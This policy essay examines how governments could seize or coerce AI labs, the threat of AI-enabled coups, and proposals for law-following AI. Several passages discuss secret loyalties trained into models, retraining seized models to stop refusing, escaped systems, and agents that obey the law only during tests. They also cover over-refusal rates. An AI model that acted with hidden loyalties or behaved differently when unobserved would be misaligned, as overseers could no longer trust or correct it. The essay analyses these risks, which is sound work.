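Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace the US military's dependence on technology firms to decades of policy. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices for the companies that made weapons. By the end of the 1970s the government had begun to outsource more of this work, and it gradually lost the capacity to develop weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Today the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its control over the models and data used to decide whom to strike.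 For example, taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, which turns data from sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations, but the contractor Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

Their evidence shows dependence on the industry more clearly than dependence on any one company. When Google left Project Maven, the program behind the platform, after employees protested in 2018, Palantir took over the contract. The Pentagon has had trouble removing Claude from its systems, but it quickly found other developers willing to accept its terms. A firm's leverage therefore lasts only as long as the state would need to replace it.

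Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that feed military AI, while still buying commercial products. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends designing military systems so that officials can swap one model for another. It argues that a human who approves each decision has little control if the supplier has decided which options the model offers and which requests it refuses. Swapping models is much cheaper than building a government lab, but it gives the military more freedom only if some supplier sells a model without the limits the military objects to.

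China has stronger powers to compel its AI labs but faces a similar problem. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalized lab could fall behind if its best researchers left or it had to answer to a slow bureaucracy, even with privileged access to state computing. This would explain why Beijing leaves its labs in private hands while surrounding them with state procurement, computing platforms and technical standards.

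A state's power over foreign companies depends on what they stand to lose. China could make Meta give up Manus because Meta earned billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers. A company with no staff, assets or customers in China could have ignored the order. Using this power abroad can also drive customers to rival suppliers. The Cairo Review expects the Fable shutdown to make openly published Chinese models more attractive to foreign governments and businesses, because Washington cannot switch off a copy that a customer already holds.

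### Three seizures

Suppose a government with clear legal authority seizes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a warehouse, then a running data center with 20,000 H100s, then a file of model weights, and nobody physically resists.

Once it seizes the chips, the government can immediately keep them from the buyer, which may be all it wants, but it cannot yet compute anything with them. To do that, it needs network equipment, people who can connect thousands of machines, and a building with about 16 megawatts of spare power, which is what the chips would draw once installed in servers with cooling. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a working site with 100,000 chips, which the industry considered remarkably fast. A government with an empty, powered data center might need only weeks.

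The running data center gives the state much more on the first day, provided the staff stay. Officials can remove the customers' work and run their own, gaining 480,000 GPU-hours a day, worth $1.2 million at $2.50 an hour. But the operator's software controls who can log in and what each machine does, and it may run from another site or country. If the company cuts the connection to that software, the government may have to erase the machines and install its own system. Customers who hold their own encryption keys can also keep their data unreadable.

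Hardware fails often in large AI data centers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and most came from hardware faults. A government without experienced operators and spare parts would probably still get useful work from a data center, but would struggle with a large training run, in which one failed chip can halt thousands of others.

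The weights are the easiest of the three to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The government could copy the file on the first day, though it might fail to keep the copy from foreign spies. Running the model takes at least 16 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and serving a whole army would take thousands more. The government also needs the developer's code, because the file doesn't include full instructions for combining the numbers it contains. If it seizes the code too, it could plausibly have the model working within days or weeks, and could then retrain it to refuse less.

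| What the government still needs | Chips | Data center | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | To build and connect servers | To assign work and make repairs | To run the model now and improve it later |
| Software | Mostly free or widely sold | The operator's control system, or a replacement | The developer's code |
| Electricity | A site with about 16 megawatts to spare | About 32 megawatts, already connected | Power for whatever machines run the model |
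| Supplies from abroad | Memory, network parts and replacement chips | Replacement chips and parts | None for the file itself |
| How fast the asset ages | Over several years | Over several years, sooner without repairs | Within months, as better models appear |

A government gains far more by seizing AI assets together than separately. If it had the data center, the weights, the code and a few dozen cooperative engineers, it could run a leading model without the developer. If it had only the data center, it could still run an openly published model the same week. A state that can accept a somewhat weaker model therefore depends much less on the leading labs than one that needs the best.

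In the long term, a state that seized an AI lab would be short of researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard compares the labs to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power. Officials could seize all of these, but in the United States they cannot use the Defense Production Act to make the researchers stay. Replacements would also be hard to hire. Baker wrote in 2021 that a first-year computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company, while a special hiring power in the Act let the government pay at most about $207,000.

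Coercion therefore works best for keeping AI from others. Officials can deny them the chips, the machines or the model on the first day, although, according to the Brown University study, even cutting the electricity might not stop an escaped system. Officials need longer to run what they have seized, and they need the lab's staff or equally skilled people to keep it at the frontier.

### Threats the state never carries out

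A government may not need to seize anything. Baker wrote that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. He was describing the Biden administration's dealings with vaccine suppliers, in which it used priority contracts and discussion but not its broader allocation power. Those companies already wanted to make and sell vaccines, so officials mostly had to settle what came first. This is weak evidence that the same approach works on a company that objects to the request itself.

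Rozenshtein applied Baker's remark to Anthropic the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty might be deliberate. Other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

Uncertainty can also favor the company. Baker thought the allocation power was so broad that presidents might hesitate to use it. Because the power has long gone unused, a company can conclude that officials are bluffing. Officials also have some reason not to test the power, because if a court rules against them, they can no longer credibly threaten to use it, at least for that kind of demand.

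Whether a company should refuse a government demand depends heavily on how quickly a court can act. Suppose a threatened order would cost a developer $250 million a month, and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will issue it. If a court would suspend the order after one month, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million. If the case would take three years, the expected cost is $3.6 billion. A company might well accept a $100 million cost to keep its usage policy, its customers' trust and the researchers who would resign if it gave in, but few could justify $3.6 billion to their shareholders.

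A company can also refuse more easily when the state needs its continuing work, because unwilling engineers are less useful to it than seized chips. The same is true when carrying out the threat would harm the government's own interests. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The administration also needed Congress to renew the Act that year.

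Hegseth did not use the Act after Anthropic defied his threat to do so. But he carried out his other threat, so the company still lost its Pentagon business. In June, Anthropic could not wait to see whether the government would act, because the export order was already in force. That order may then have served as an unspoken threat when officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

### A leader who needs fewer people

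Officials usually defend emergency powers as a way to protect the public, but a leader could also use them to stay in office illegally. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must process them, so a plot can be stopped if enough soldiers or officials refuse.

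On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. Senior officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not obeyed.

If AI systems did the work of those officers, the refusal might never come. Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers:

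- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who opposed it.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power. Emergency powers over AI matter most for an executive coup. A president could use allocation orders to reserve computing for loyal agencies, or take a model's weights and retrain the model to obey him. Each step might look like ordinary crisis management.

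One reply is that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including most officials and most AI companies, so many people would act to stop it. But they would have to notice in time. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law was public and lasted about six hours, whereas an agency could replace its staff with AI over several years with no single event to alert opponents.

Another reply, based on the three seizures, is that a leader who took over a lab would need its engineers, and they could refuse, as the Korean officers did. That protection exists today but may weaken. The Cairo Review notes that Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 about models coming closer to improving themselves without human intervention. If models become able to do this, a leader could keep a seized model up to date with very few willing people.

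Giving the state too little power is also dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors warn that the heads of AI companies might attempt a coup, and a government without authority over compute or models would have fewer ways to stop them. The risk of a coup is therefore a better argument for dividing control than for leaving it with the companies.

Safeguards can also make other dangers worse. In the discussion published with *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant considers the view that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that view, a measure that cut the chance of a human coup by five percentage points but raised the chance of an AI takeover by one point would do more harm than good. Giving many agencies copies of a dangerous model might have that effect, because each additional copy could escape. Stricter audits of how models behave could reduce both risks.

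### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders when they replace people who might have refused. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their users only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". An essay in Lawfare illustrates the danger with Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed, but an AI agent has no fear of punishment.

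O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues explain in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that the proposal combines a way of designing AI systems with legal requirements to use that design. The legal requirements are essential in the United States, where the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could let the Pentagon exclude a developer for building in such refusals. A statute could require the refusals. Congress would then be setting the limits, which would also answer Thompson's complaint about unelected executives.

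Deciding what is unlawful is harder. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that some conduct is harmless when one person does it but harmful when AI agents do it at great speed and scale. Even rare errors would add up. Suppose a military's agents receive a million orders a day, ten of them clearly criminal. If the agents refuse nine of the ten but also refuse one lawful order in a thousand, they will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders a day, and fewer than one refusal in a hundred will be justified. Commanders would soon want to turn off the agents' ability to refuse. Limiting refusals to a few grave crimes, as O'Keefe et al. broadly suggest, should reduce these mistakes.

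*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, raises the possibility of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when oversight weakens. A leader with the model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing illegal orders. The safeguard therefore needs outside checks on which version of a model the government is running.

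People can also keep some decisions for themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since human control helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Countries would need a way to check that their rivals complied, which is harder for software than for missiles.

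Law-following AI would do little to restrain the use of lawful emergency powers. For example, a law-following agent would help British officials enforce emergency regulations unless it could recognize that the regulations were invalid. Courts and legislatures would still have to limit what emergency law allows.

### Court review and expiry dates

Judges can review an emergency order only if somebody sues and the order lasts long enough for a ruling, which the Fable order did not. Even then, they may defer to the government on security. If officials needed a court's approval before retraining a seized model, with a short exception for immediate danger, the government would have to justify the retraining before it gained anything it could not easily give back.

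Expiry dates on emergency orders make the government justify the emergency again, and they work well for physical property. When an order over a data center lapses, the owner can put its customers back on the machines. When an order over a model lapses, the government may still have its copy of the weights and any version it has retrained. An expiry clause for models would have to require officials to delete every copy and let an independent inspector search for any that remained. Even then, the inspector could confirm that the disclosed copies had been deleted but could not easily prove that no others existed.
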